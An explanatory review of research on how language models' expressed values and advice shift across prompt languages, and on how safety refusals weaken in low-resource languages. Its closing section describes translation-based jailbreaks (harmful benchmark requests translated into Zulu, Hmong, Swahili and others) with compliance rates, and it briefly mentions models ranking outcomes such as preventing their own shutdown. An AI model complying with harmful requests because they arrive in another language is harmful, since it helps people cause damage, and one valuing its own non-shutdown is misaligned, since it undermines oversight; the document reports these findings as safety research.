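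The measure can mislead when the model has to pick one option, as it does in many studies, because a single answer can never match a divided population. In the example, the closest single answer is "agree", at a distance of 0.23, even though more Egyptians chose "strongly agree", because the distance is smallest for the median respondent's answer. A model could therefore seem to move towards a population just by giving more moderate answers.

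A model's answers can also be close to a country's simply because that country is near the world average. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. The resulting profiles were all close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. The models came closest to India, but mainly because India's scores are near the world average. To adjust for this, they divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' distance from that country. On this measure, the United States scored far higher than any other country. All of the prompts named a country, so the study can't show the effect of language alone.

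### Does better command of a language help?

In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) ran an early version of the test on three multilingual models that fill in missing words and don't follow instructions. They turned survey questions into sentences with a gap, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", and compared the probabilities the models gave to "important" and "unimportant". They used 13 languages, including Greek, Korean and Bengali, and matched each with one country where many of its speakers live.

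On the WVS questions, 42% to 51% of language pairs differed significantly, depending on the model. But these differences did not match those between the countries, and none of the correlations with either survey was significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship. Still, some of the correlations were positive and others negative, and the models often disagreed, including two trained on Wikipedia. If each model had absorbed the values of each language's speakers, the models' answers should have been more alike.

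These models had no post-training, so an assistant persona can't have hidden the differences between languages. But they were weak by current standards, and a model that is poor at Bengali may have learned little about the values of Bengali speakers.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether models' answers get closer to those of a language's speakers as the models get better at the language. The researchers compared three sizes of Google's Gemma with three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each reply as for or against, and the researchers correlated the share in favour with that of real respondents in WVS and European Values Study data.

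Among the Gemma models, better scores on language benchmarks went with closer cultural fit in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this held only in English. There was no significant relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the models with better scores fitted worse. These trends are uncertain because each family had only three models, but they show that better benchmark scores don't guarantee a closer fit.

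A model's consistency predicted how well its answers fit the human data better than its language ability did. All six models' answers varied more when questions were reworded than the human data varied when the researchers resampled it. Random variation limits how strongly two sets of answers can correlate, so a steadier model may score higher without having learned anything about Danes. The best fit was a correlation of around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the human data correlated at 0.7 to 0.95, so national populations resembled each other much more than the models resembled any of them.

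Rystrøm and colleagues also checked whether the models' answers were closer to values in the language's home countries or to American values. Five of the six models were closer to American values in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. The typical-speaker prediction therefore did worst in Dutch, which should have been an easy case because it is spoken mainly in one country.

### Changing the language and naming the country

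In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) compared the two methods directly by giving ten models 63 items from the WVS and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from a particular cultural perspective. The 2025 preprint describes a dataset of 332,640 responses, with translations corrected by first-language speakers.

Prompting in a country's language and naming its culture both changed the answers, but naming the culture brought them closer to those of the country's respondents. Doing both brought them no closer than naming the culture in English. All ten models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. They stayed biased towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan whatever the prompt.

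The result for the combined prompt is the most informative. If Korean text gave a model access to a Korean persona that it could not construct from English, asking for a Korean perspective in Korean should work better than asking for one in English. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found no such benefit, which they had not expected.

Liu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about matching the prompt language to the country. They tested eight models on 144 WVS questions in eight languages, covering ten countries. Matching the language brought the models' answers closer to those of the country's people in over 82% of 240 comparisons. These comparisons include prompts that also named the country or gave examples of its people's answers, and the percentage counts small and large improvements equally.

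The paper reports detailed scores for China and Germany. Averaged over the eight models, prompting in Chinese without naming China raised the alignment score from 0.812 to 0.837, and prompting in German raised it from 0.841 to 0.861. An English persona prompt, which told the model to pretend to be from the country, raised the scores about as much, to 0.836 and 0.861. Combining the two raised them further. The effects varied between models. For GPT-5, the newest model, Chinese added 0.025 and the English persona prompt added 0.061. German did not improve its score, but the persona prompt added 0.030. Once GPT-5 had the persona prompt, changing the language added almost nothing for either country, which is similar to what Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found.

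Prompting in the local language may still help models predict what people think. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a test in which models predicted the average answers of survey participants in 16 named societies. Switching from English to the local language reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.11 points on the response scale. It also reduced the models' understatement of differences between societies by 22% to 69%, depending on the model, but every model still showed less variation between societies than the survey did.

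The effect can also depend on the model's origin and the questionnaire. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared American and Chinese models with respondents from both countries. On a questionnaire about moral foundations, using a country's language moved a model's answers towards those of its people more readily when the model came from that country. On the World Values Survey, using a country's language seemed to help models adopt the persona of someone from that country.

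### Four newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to four models: Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used seven languages and 13 countries, with several countries for Arabic, English and Spanish. One prompt contained only the question, in the local language. The other three added a sentence in the same language. For Egypt, the user said "I am from Egypt", told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how someone from Egypt would answer.

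The table shows how much closer the model's answers were to the human answers with each prompt than with an English prompt that named no country. A negative number means the model's answers were further away.

| Model | Local language only | User states country | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
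| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing only the prompt's language left three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of people who speak it. The answers moved by an average of 0.105 to 0.137 on the 0-to-1 scale, but not consistently towards the speakers' answers. Some of this movement may be noise, since the number of responses works out at one for each model, question, country and prompt. Three of the 13 countries are English-speaking, so their language-only prompt is the same as the baseline. Leaving them out would raise the other figures by about 30% at most.

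The improvements from naming a country are modest too. In English, the models' answers started 0.31 to 0.37 away from the human answers. The best prompt reduced this distance by about a fifth for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, a tenth for Qwen and only 6% for Claude. No prompt could remove all of it, because each model gave one answer and the people disagreed among themselves. Gemini's scores also exclude many questions that it refused or hedged on, as it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

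The models did best on countries whose answers differ sharply from those of English-speaking countries, including Jordan, Egypt, India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, the prompts improved the models' answers little or made them worse. By subject, the models did best on religion and less well on democracy and trust in institutions. This suggests that they can reproduce broad differences between countries, for example that Jordanians are more religious than Britons, but are less reliable on the details.

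Jais-2-8B-Chat, a small model, was built for Arabic, but its answers moved slightly away from those of people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when it was asked to predict them. The answers of all four larger general models moved closer.

Wedgwood and colleagues used the same survey as Liu and colleagues and similar measures of distance, but their results for language differed. The studies also covered different models and countries, but the wording of the task may explain most of the difference. Wedgwood and colleagues told the model to choose the option closest to its own view. Liu and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option, which can lead the model to estimate how a group of people would answer. A question in Chinese then suggests that the group is Chinese. If so, the language of the prompt affects whose answers the model predicts but has little effect on the view it expresses as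 its own.

### Arabic questions and Arabic personas

Translating a whole prompt changes both the survey question and the description of the person the model is supposed to answer as. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) separated the two. It tested JEV, a model released in September 2026 that assigns a probability to each answer option instead of writing text. JEV answered Hofstede's 24 items as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas matched on age and gender, and also with no persona.

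Hofstede scores include a constant that the researcher chooses, and the constants behind the published national scores are not public. The distance between a model's score and a country's score is therefore unknown, which also makes Sukiennik and colleagues' ranking of countries uncertain. Asseri and Asseri avoided this problem by measuring the difference between the scores of JEV's Saudi and American personas, which cancels out the constant. They compared this difference with the one between the published Saudi and American scores.

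The table shows how much of the published difference JEV reproduced, counting only movement in the same direction as that difference.

| Language of the survey items | Instructions and persona in English | Instructions and persona in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 103.5% | 97.2% |
| Arabic | 71.6% | 70.2% |

Translating the questions into Arabic reduced the difference between Saudis and Americans by about 29.5 percentage points on average. Translating the instructions and persona reduced it by 3.9 points, which could be due to chance. JEV distinguished Saudis from Americans in both languages, but less so when the questions were in Arabic. We would expect the opposite if Arabic made a Saudi character more vivid.

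In English, the Saudi personas agreed more strongly than the American ones that employees should never break an organisation's rules, but in Arabic their answers were almost the same. The reason may be the translation, or Arabic in general. The study used only one Arabic version of the questionnaire, so its results can't separate the two explanations. A difference that disappears on particular items looks more like an effect of wording than a change in the personas' character, although JEV's developer says the model learned mainly from English and is less accurate in other languages.

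The percentage can be high even if JEV portrayed Saudis inaccurately. In Asseri and Asseri's main format, the full difference between the Saudi and American personas was off by about 60% of the published difference in both languages. The biggest error was on long-term orientation, where JEV placed Saudis below Americans but the published scores place them above.

The test without a persona bears most directly on the several-characters account. On a scale from JEV's answers as American personas (0) to its answers as Saudi personas (1), its answers without a persona in the main format fell at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. In the other seven formats, its answers were closer to the Saudi end in Arabic than in English, but in six of them the Arabic answers still fell between −0.08 and 0.03, about level with the American personas. In the seventh, Asseri and Asseri asked which answer an undescribed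 survey respondent would choose, and JEV's answers fell at 0.53 in Arabic and 0.13 in English. This fits the idea that language matters more when a model has to guess who is answering, but it is a single result from an unusual model, and Saudi Arabia is only one of many Arabic-speaking countries.

### Liberal answers in six languages

Surveys force a model to choose among fixed options. *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (Piper, 2025), published in the online magazine The Argument, combined survey questions with requests for advice. Piper wrote 15 questions based on the WVS, paid people to translate them from English into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times in each language.

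Most of the answers were liberal and secular in every language. The models strongly rejected the ideas that a son's education matters more than a daughter's and that men make better leaders, although many people in the countries concerned accept them. The models often declined to say whether people who dress or identify as the opposite sex deserve equal treatment, but when they answered, they typically agreed strongly, whereas only 12% of World Values Survey respondents strongly agree. In every language, ChatGPT advised a parent who disapproved of a gay son to listen without judging him.

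ChatGPT and DeepSeek shifted differently between English and Chinese. When Piper asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT put tolerance first in English and good manners first in Chinese, but DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese. DeepSeek also discouraged a user from attending a protest when asked in Chinese but not when asked in English, while ChatGPT gave advice on protesting in both languages. If any model would learn the same cultural values from text in a given language, the two models should have shifted in similar ways.

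Piper's test is small and informal, and three repetitions are too few to distinguish a modest effect of language from random variation. But it shows that an Arabic or Hindi prompt isn't enough to make these models express conservative views that are common among the language's speakers. She also noticed that Claude reasoned in English in the chat window before answering in the user's language. If other models do this too, it could help explain why their answers are so similar across languages. However, most of her results came through a programming interface, where she did not observe the reasoning.

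### Typical speakers and typical writers

These results count strongly against the version of the several-characters account in which the prompt's language calls up a character who resembles a typical speaker. They are weaker evidence against other versions, because a character learned from a language's web text may not resemble survey respondents who speak it. Arora and colleagues point out that a small, unrepresentative group edits each Wikipedia, and that web archives contain more text from people with good internet access. They also cite evidence that people express different opinions on Twitter than in surveys. An Arabic character learned from such text might be more secular than most Arabic speakers. Prompting in Arabic could then change the character without bringing the model's answers closer to those of Arabic speakers in the WVS.

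To test this defence, researchers would have to measure the opinions expressed in a model's Arabic training text and check whether the model's Arabic answers move towards them. The studies above compare models with people, not with their training text.

The effect of naming a country also limits what the account can explain. If a model's answers move closer to those of Egyptians when it is asked to answer as one, it must already have some information about Egyptian opinion, yet an Arabic question alone rarely leads it to use that information. Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, describe a similar gap in cultural knowledge: models often give English-centred answers in other languages, but give more local ones when the prompt states the cultural context. In the persona selection model, language seems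 to be weak evidence about which character should answer, while an explicit instruction is strong evidence. That would fit a model whose post-training has left most of the probability on one assistant persona.

An assistant that adapts to its user would also behave differently from a typical speaker. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, stating the user's country brought all four models' answers slightly closer to those of people in that country than the language alone did, by 0.012 to 0.028. But a model has little reason to adapt when asked for its own view, since an adviser can take account of a user's background without sharing the user's opinions. Requests for advice are a fairer test of adaptation, because a good answer depends on the user's circumstances.

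## Do the differences appear in real conversations and everyday advice?

Differences between languages also appear in everyday use. In a study of real conversations, Claude's replies were on average warmer in Hindi and Arabic and more rigorous in English and Russian. In an experiment on personal advice, models recommended confrontation less often when the question was in another language. Telling a model in English to answer as a native speaker of that language reproduced only part of the change. These results are averages over thousands of replies. Other changes in context also shift the values a model expresses, sometimes more than language does.

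### Finding values in ordinary replies

People who want help with a cover letter or a quarrel with a sister don't ask a model what it values, so researchers have to infer its values from what its replies emphasise. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this at Anthropic in *Values in the Wild*. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping it, the reply expresses "personal agency".

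"Values in the Wild" took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply relied more on interpretation than on facts. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values in each reply, which produced a list of 3,307. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that the labels fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. The most common values were "helpfulness", in 23.4% of conversations, and "professionalism", in 22.9%. Many others depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Claude echoed a value the user had expressed in 20.1% of conversations where it supported the user's values, compared with 1.2% where it strongly resisted them.

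A fair comparison of languages therefore has to account for what users ask and the values they bring to the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, tried to do this in five steps.

1. Researchers grouped the 3,307 values by meaning, by hand, which left 339.
2. They sampled 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks, in equal parts from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. This gave roughly 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.
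3. Claude marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in each conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
4. The researchers controlled statistically for task, topic and user values, so that a language would not look warm merely because its users asked for more wedding speeches.
5. They used dimensionality reduction, which finds the values that tend to occur together and summarises them in a few axes.

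This produced four axes. The table shows the languages that Anthropic places towards the ends of each.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages towards each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic / English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing / accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian |
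| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, transparency / results orientation, optimisation | Dutch / Indonesian |

Anthropic reports that the four axes capture 15% of the variation in Claude's values. According to *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, The Decoder's news report on the study, this is 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls. The figure measures how much of the information in 339 labels is kept when four numbers replace them, not how much of the variation language explains. If the labels were unrelated and equally variable, four axes would capture only about 1%, so the axes reflect real patterns.

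But the four axes leave 85% of the variation unexplained, so they may miss some differences between languages. For example, Huang and colleagues found that Claude occasionally expressed "filial piety". If it did so more often in Chinese, that would be better evidence of a culturally specific character than a general rise in warmth, but the value is so rare that the increase would hardly change the scores on any of the axes.

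### Differences between languages and between models

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of the plan's quality.

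Claude leaned in opposite directions in English and Arabic on all four axes. However, these positions are relative to the average conversation, so Claude could put accuracy ahead of warmth in every language and still lean towards warmth in Arabic if accuracy's lead were smaller there. The ends of an axis aren't always opposites, either. The Decoder notes that candour and execution could appear in the same conversation, as could depth and brevity. Claude's lean towards execution in Indonesian therefore doesn't necessarily make its replies less honest.

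Anthropic measures the differences between models in standard deviations of the positions across all conversations. Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 towards caution, a gap of 0.38. If the positions follow bell curves of similar width, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. The same two models were 0.37 apart on depth and brevity, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were 0.27 apart on warmth and rigour. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation across conversations.

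In its text, Anthropic names the languages at the ends of each axis but doesn't state the distance between them. Languages differed most on warmth versus rigour and candour versus execution. They differed least on deference versus caution and depth versus brevity, the two axes on which models differed most. Switching from Arabic to English therefore has a different effect from switching between Claude models.

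This is weak evidence against the uneven-training explanation. Anthropic thinks that character training, the part of post-training that shapes the assistant's manner, probably accounts for some of the differences between models. If the same training had less effect in some languages, we might expect languages to differ along the same axes as models. But Anthropic doesn't know which training decisions produced either set of differences. It suggests that languages may differ in both the amount and kind of training data they have, since professional writing may be overrepresented in some of them. Claude may also be following each language's conversational norms, and Anthropic is unsure how much of the variation is desirable.

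### Who labelled the replies, and who wrote to Claude?

Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also labelled the values. It may recognise warmth more readily in some languages than in others. Hindi speakers, for example, have to choose between more and less respectful words for "you", and a labeller might count the respectful form as warmth when a Hindi speaker would find it merely correct. The Decoder reports that Anthropic checked for such bias by manually reviewing labels and testing 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule it out entirely. The value names are in English, which Huang and colleagues warn may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives.

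Differences between users are harder to control for. Statistical controls can only remove differences that the labels record, and Anthropic acknowledges that age, profession, region and subtler differences in tone may also affect Claude's replies. Suppose a student writes in Hindi and a financial analyst writes in English, and both ask for feedback on a business plan. The task and topic match, but the student may write in a chattier style and get a chattier answer. Controlling for the values users express may not help much. In the 2025 study, users stated no explicit value in 54.9% of conversations. If the newer labels are similarly sparse, this control would make little difference for about half of the sample.

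These results also don't measure safety limits. Claude defers more in Arabic in the sense that it accommodates people's preferences more in ordinary tasks, which doesn't show that it is more willing to explain how to make a poison. Refusals would barely affect the averages, since Huang and colleagues found strong resistance to the user in only 3.0% of conversations.

### Advice in Korean and advice from a "native Korean speaker"

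To isolate the effect of language, researchers have to send models the same request in each language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, used 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, divided equally among work, friends, relationships and family. They machine-translated the questions into 12 languages and put them to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and several open-weight Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 models.

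One study compared prompting a model in another language with asking it in English to act as a native speaker of that language. For Korean, the model first read the question and answered in Korean, then translated its answer into English for scoring. In the persona version, it was told "You are a native Korean speaker", then read the question and answered in English. One question concerned a boyfriend who responds to all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. Its English answer with the Korean persona told him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

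Averaged over all models and languages, the persona answers contained more positive and friendly words. However, GPT-4o rated them as less concrete and less attentive to people's feelings, and they contained less practical guidance, such as planning what to say or anticipating the consequences. Compared with ordinary English answers, guidance was 0.54 standardised units lower when models answered in the other language and 0.98 lower with the persona prompt. Length may explain part of this gap, since the persona answers in the German and Dutch examples that Won and Hu print are shorter and have less room for practical steps.

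The averages also don't describe the leading models well. Claude Opus 4.6's guidance fell by 0.23 when it answered in another language and by only 0.15 with the persona prompt. For GPT-5.5, the drops were almost equal, at 0.46 and 0.51. The large losses with the persona prompt came from GPT-4o and the Gemma and Qwen models. GPT-5.5 was also more attentive to feelings with the persona prompt than when it answered in other languages, the reverse of the overall pattern.

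Won and Hu also made the models choose between confrontation, disengagement and redirection (which includes mediation and compromise). The instruction to choose was in English in every condition. The table shows how often the models chose confrontation. With the original English questions, they chose it 34.1% of the time.

| Languages | Question translated, then put back into English | Question in the language, model told to answer in English | Question in the language, model told to answer in it | English question with persona prompt |
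|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 33.0% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 28.0% |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1% | 28.7% | 27.5% | 31.5% |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 37.2% | 35.1% | 34.1% | 37.0% |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3% | 32.2% | 30.7% | 33.4% |
| All 12 | 35.4% | 30.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |

Mistranslation is unlikely to have caused the main shift. If translation had made the disputes sound milder, the questions translated back into English should also have led to fewer confrontations, but they led to slightly more. The gap between the language and persona conditions also persisted when Won and Hu kept only the closest translations.

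Most of the change came from asking the question in another language, which alone reduced confrontation by 4.0 percentage points. Also telling the model to answer in that language brought the reduction to 5.3 points. The persona prompt reduced confrontation by 1.8 points.

Confrontation became 11 points less common in the three East Asian languages, by far the largest change, and was unchanged in the Germanic languages. A shortage of text doesn't explain this, because Chinese and Japanese have more web text than Dutch or Swedish. The pattern looks more like a cultural association, and the persona prompt produced a similar pattern. Confrontation was 9 points less common with the East Asian personas than with the Germanic ones, so the persona prompt reproduced most of the 11-point difference between the two groups of languages. In every group, however, confrontation was 3 to 5 points more common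 with the personas than when the models worked in the languages themselves.

Claude Opus 4.6 changed most. It chose confrontation in 38.4% of cases when the questions had been translated and put back into English, but in only 19.3% when it worked in the other languages. With the persona prompt, the figure was 30.4%. The mid-sized Gemma model hardly changed, going from 26.1% to 25.5%. Opus 4.6 had voted the same way in every language on nearly 94% of the Swiss referendum proposals, so consistent answers about public policy evidently don't guarantee consistent advice about family conflicts.

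### What the persona prompt leaves out

These results are evidence against the simplest several-characters account, in which a Korean question makes the model answer as a native Korean speaker. If the language did only that, the English persona prompt should have had about the same effect as asking in Korean.

These results don't rule out the possibility that the model is answering as a character the prompt doesn't describe. When asked to answer in English as a native Korean speaker, it might imagine someone living in Toronto. Korean text might evoke a Korean advice columnist or a cautious older colleague, with habits the model never learned to associate with the words "native Korean speaker". Won and Hu tried two other wordings, in which the speaker "grew up using" or "currently uses" the language. The recommendations still leaned more towards confrontation than answers in the language itself,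 but neither wording named a country, an age or a profession.

An assistant adapting to its user could also produce this result, because the persona prompt describes the model, not the user. An English question in which the user says she is Korean would have tested this, but Won and Hu did not include one.

Won and Hu did not compare the advice with what speakers of each language would say, so their study can't show which version is more culturally accurate. The disputes also come from an English-language forum and may reflect its users' assumptions even after translation.

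### Language and other changes of context

A model's preferences can also change within one language. In *LLMs Contain Multitudεs*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, all in English. The models either answered the question on its own or made the choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

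In one set of questions, the models chose which of two countries had, for instance, a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between contexts. The researchers ran all the checks on the larger Llama model. For that model, changing the task had a significant effect in 37% of tests, paraphrasing the question in 10%, and changing the randomness of the output in 5%, about what chance would produce. All five models favoured countries of the Global South more when writing a video script than when given only the question.

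The other set covered 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing the AI's own shutdown. Their overall ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. At the median, the amount of money a model implicitly treated as equal to a human life was 1.89 times as high in one context as in another.

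Trhlik and colleagues did not vary the language, so their figures can't be compared directly with the results above. They adapted their method from Mazeika and colleagues, who had found that models kept a coherent set of preferences when the questions were translated into seven languages. This could mean language matters less than the task, but the stable overall order in Trhlik and colleagues' results hid many smaller changes, and the same may be true when questions are translated.

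In *GYROval*, changing the model's role in a scenario shifted the model's scores several times as much as switching between English and Russian did.

The effect of the task also has more than one explanation. A model writing a Reddit post may pick the option that suits the post, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate changes in the model's preferences from its predictions of what the user wants. The same uncertainty applies to a question in Korean. If switching from an essay to a video script can reorder a model's preferences within English, a different order in Korean is not by itself evidence that the model has a different character in each language. Researchers could compare the two effects by translating Trhlik and colleagues' questions and varying both language and task in the same experiment.

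## How much less safe are models in low-resource languages?

Most models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English, but many of the replies are deflections, which neither help nor refuse. By automated counts, the leading models of 2026 usually give harmful help only a few percentage points more often in African languages than in English, and sometimes less often. Some smaller models give it many times as often as in English. These counts are least reliable in the languages where models do worst.

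### The first measurements

In 2023, two studies showed that translating a harmful request could be enough to get past a leading model's refusals. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into 12 languages. They gave the translations to GPT-4, translated its replies back into English and sorted them by hand. The table shows some of the results.

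| Language | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |

The study's 79% figure is the share of instructions for which the model gave harmful help in at least one of the last four languages. That is the right measure of the risk from someone who can try several languages in turn. For someone who speaks only one of them, the average compliance rate of 35% is more relevant.

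In the unclear replies, GPT-4 often translated the instruction or named its language instead of answering, and it sometimes misread a word. Later studies had to deal with the same problem. GPT-4 gave harmful help less often in Hmong than in Zulu, but it refused less than 5% of the Hmong instructions. Among the replies that clearly helped or clearly refused, 86% helped in Hmong and 76% in Zulu.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a widely reused set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, complied with 0.63% of the requests in English and an average of 4.34% in three high-resource languages, 11.32% in three medium-resource ones and 14.92% in three low-resource ones. GPT-4's compliance rate rose from 0.95% in English to 10.16%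 in the low-resource languages.

The rates behind these averages vary widely, even between languages in the same category. ChatGPT complied with 28.25% of the requests in Bengali but only 7.94% in Swahili, though both count as low-resource. It complied with 18.10% in Thai, a medium-resource language. The two studies also classify languages differently. Yong and colleagues count Bengali as medium-resource, while Deng and colleagues count it as low-resource.

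The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference between GPT-4's compliance rates of 10% in one study and 35% in the other. In Bengali, which both studies included, the rates were almost the same, at 12.7% and 13.27%. Poor translation wasn't the main cause of the failures. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average compliance rate outside English rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%.

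When a known jailbreak prompt was added to the requests, ChatGPT complied with 72.06% of them in English and 80.92% on average in the other languages. Compliance varied little with how much text was available in a language. The jailbreak prompt is a much stronger attack than translation, so these rates are not a baseline for later tests of translation alone.

### A joint test by government institutes

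The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together government bodies that test AI, published a larger comparison in January 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the work, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The teams tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

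The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks. Human annotators in the participating institutes judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score.

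Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in languages with less text. Both models stayed within about 10% to 15% of their English scores in every language. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Annotators found 127 jailbreak prompts with real differences between the Korean and English replies. The attack succeeded only in Korean for 98 of these prompts and only in English for the other 29.

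Results in Swahili were especially uneven. The two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm, so it is hard to predict how a model will respond just from knowing that a request is in Swahili. The Kenyan annotators saw some replies that gave partial instructions before refusing, and others that switched into English, repeated the question or answered a different one. An acceptable reply has to be relevant, so a low score can reflect poor Swahili as well as harmful help.

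English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. The results are a limited guide to current systems because both models date from 2024 and there was only a single run, with few annotators for most languages.

### Does translation alone still work?

A May 2026 study suggests that translating harmful requests into low-resource languages rarely gets commercial models to comply. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) machine-translated requests from the MultiJail dataset into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and labelled the replies by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded a 10% compliance rate, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Differences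 between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, because Marx and Dunaiski used only the 47 requests that translated best. DeepSeek's rates therefore correspond to about eight and six harmful replies. If a model gave no harmful replies in English and five in Xhosa, the difference would narrowly miss significance on a standard test. Every model complied least often in English, as we would expect if there were a small real difference that the study could not confirm.

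They also overstate the improvement since 2023, because they compare their results with a rate of 83.49% for ChatGPT in Swahili, which was measured with an added jailbreak prompt. With translation alone, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.94%, lower than DeepSeek's.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) offers a better comparison because it reused AdvBench. GPT-4o complied with 0.77% of the instructions in Bengali, compared with 13.27% for GPT-4 in 2023. An automated judge labelled the newer replies, but that probably can't explain such a large drop. Smaller open models did much worse. Qwen2.5-14B complied with none of the instructions in English and 44.81% in Swahili. By contrast, on a second set of 200 requests in ten languages, Claude Sonnet 4 was least safe in English and Swahili, with 6.0% unsafe replies in each,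 compared with 1.5% in Bengali.

The pattern also changes when an attacker does more than translate a harmful request. Marx and Dunaiski tested models on 55 longer conversations designed to draw out harmful help. Depending on the model, they complied in 52.7% to 83.6% of the conversations in English and 41.8% to 70.9% in Swahili. Rates in Xhosa and Zulu were lower still, but many of the replies were gibberish or irrelevant.

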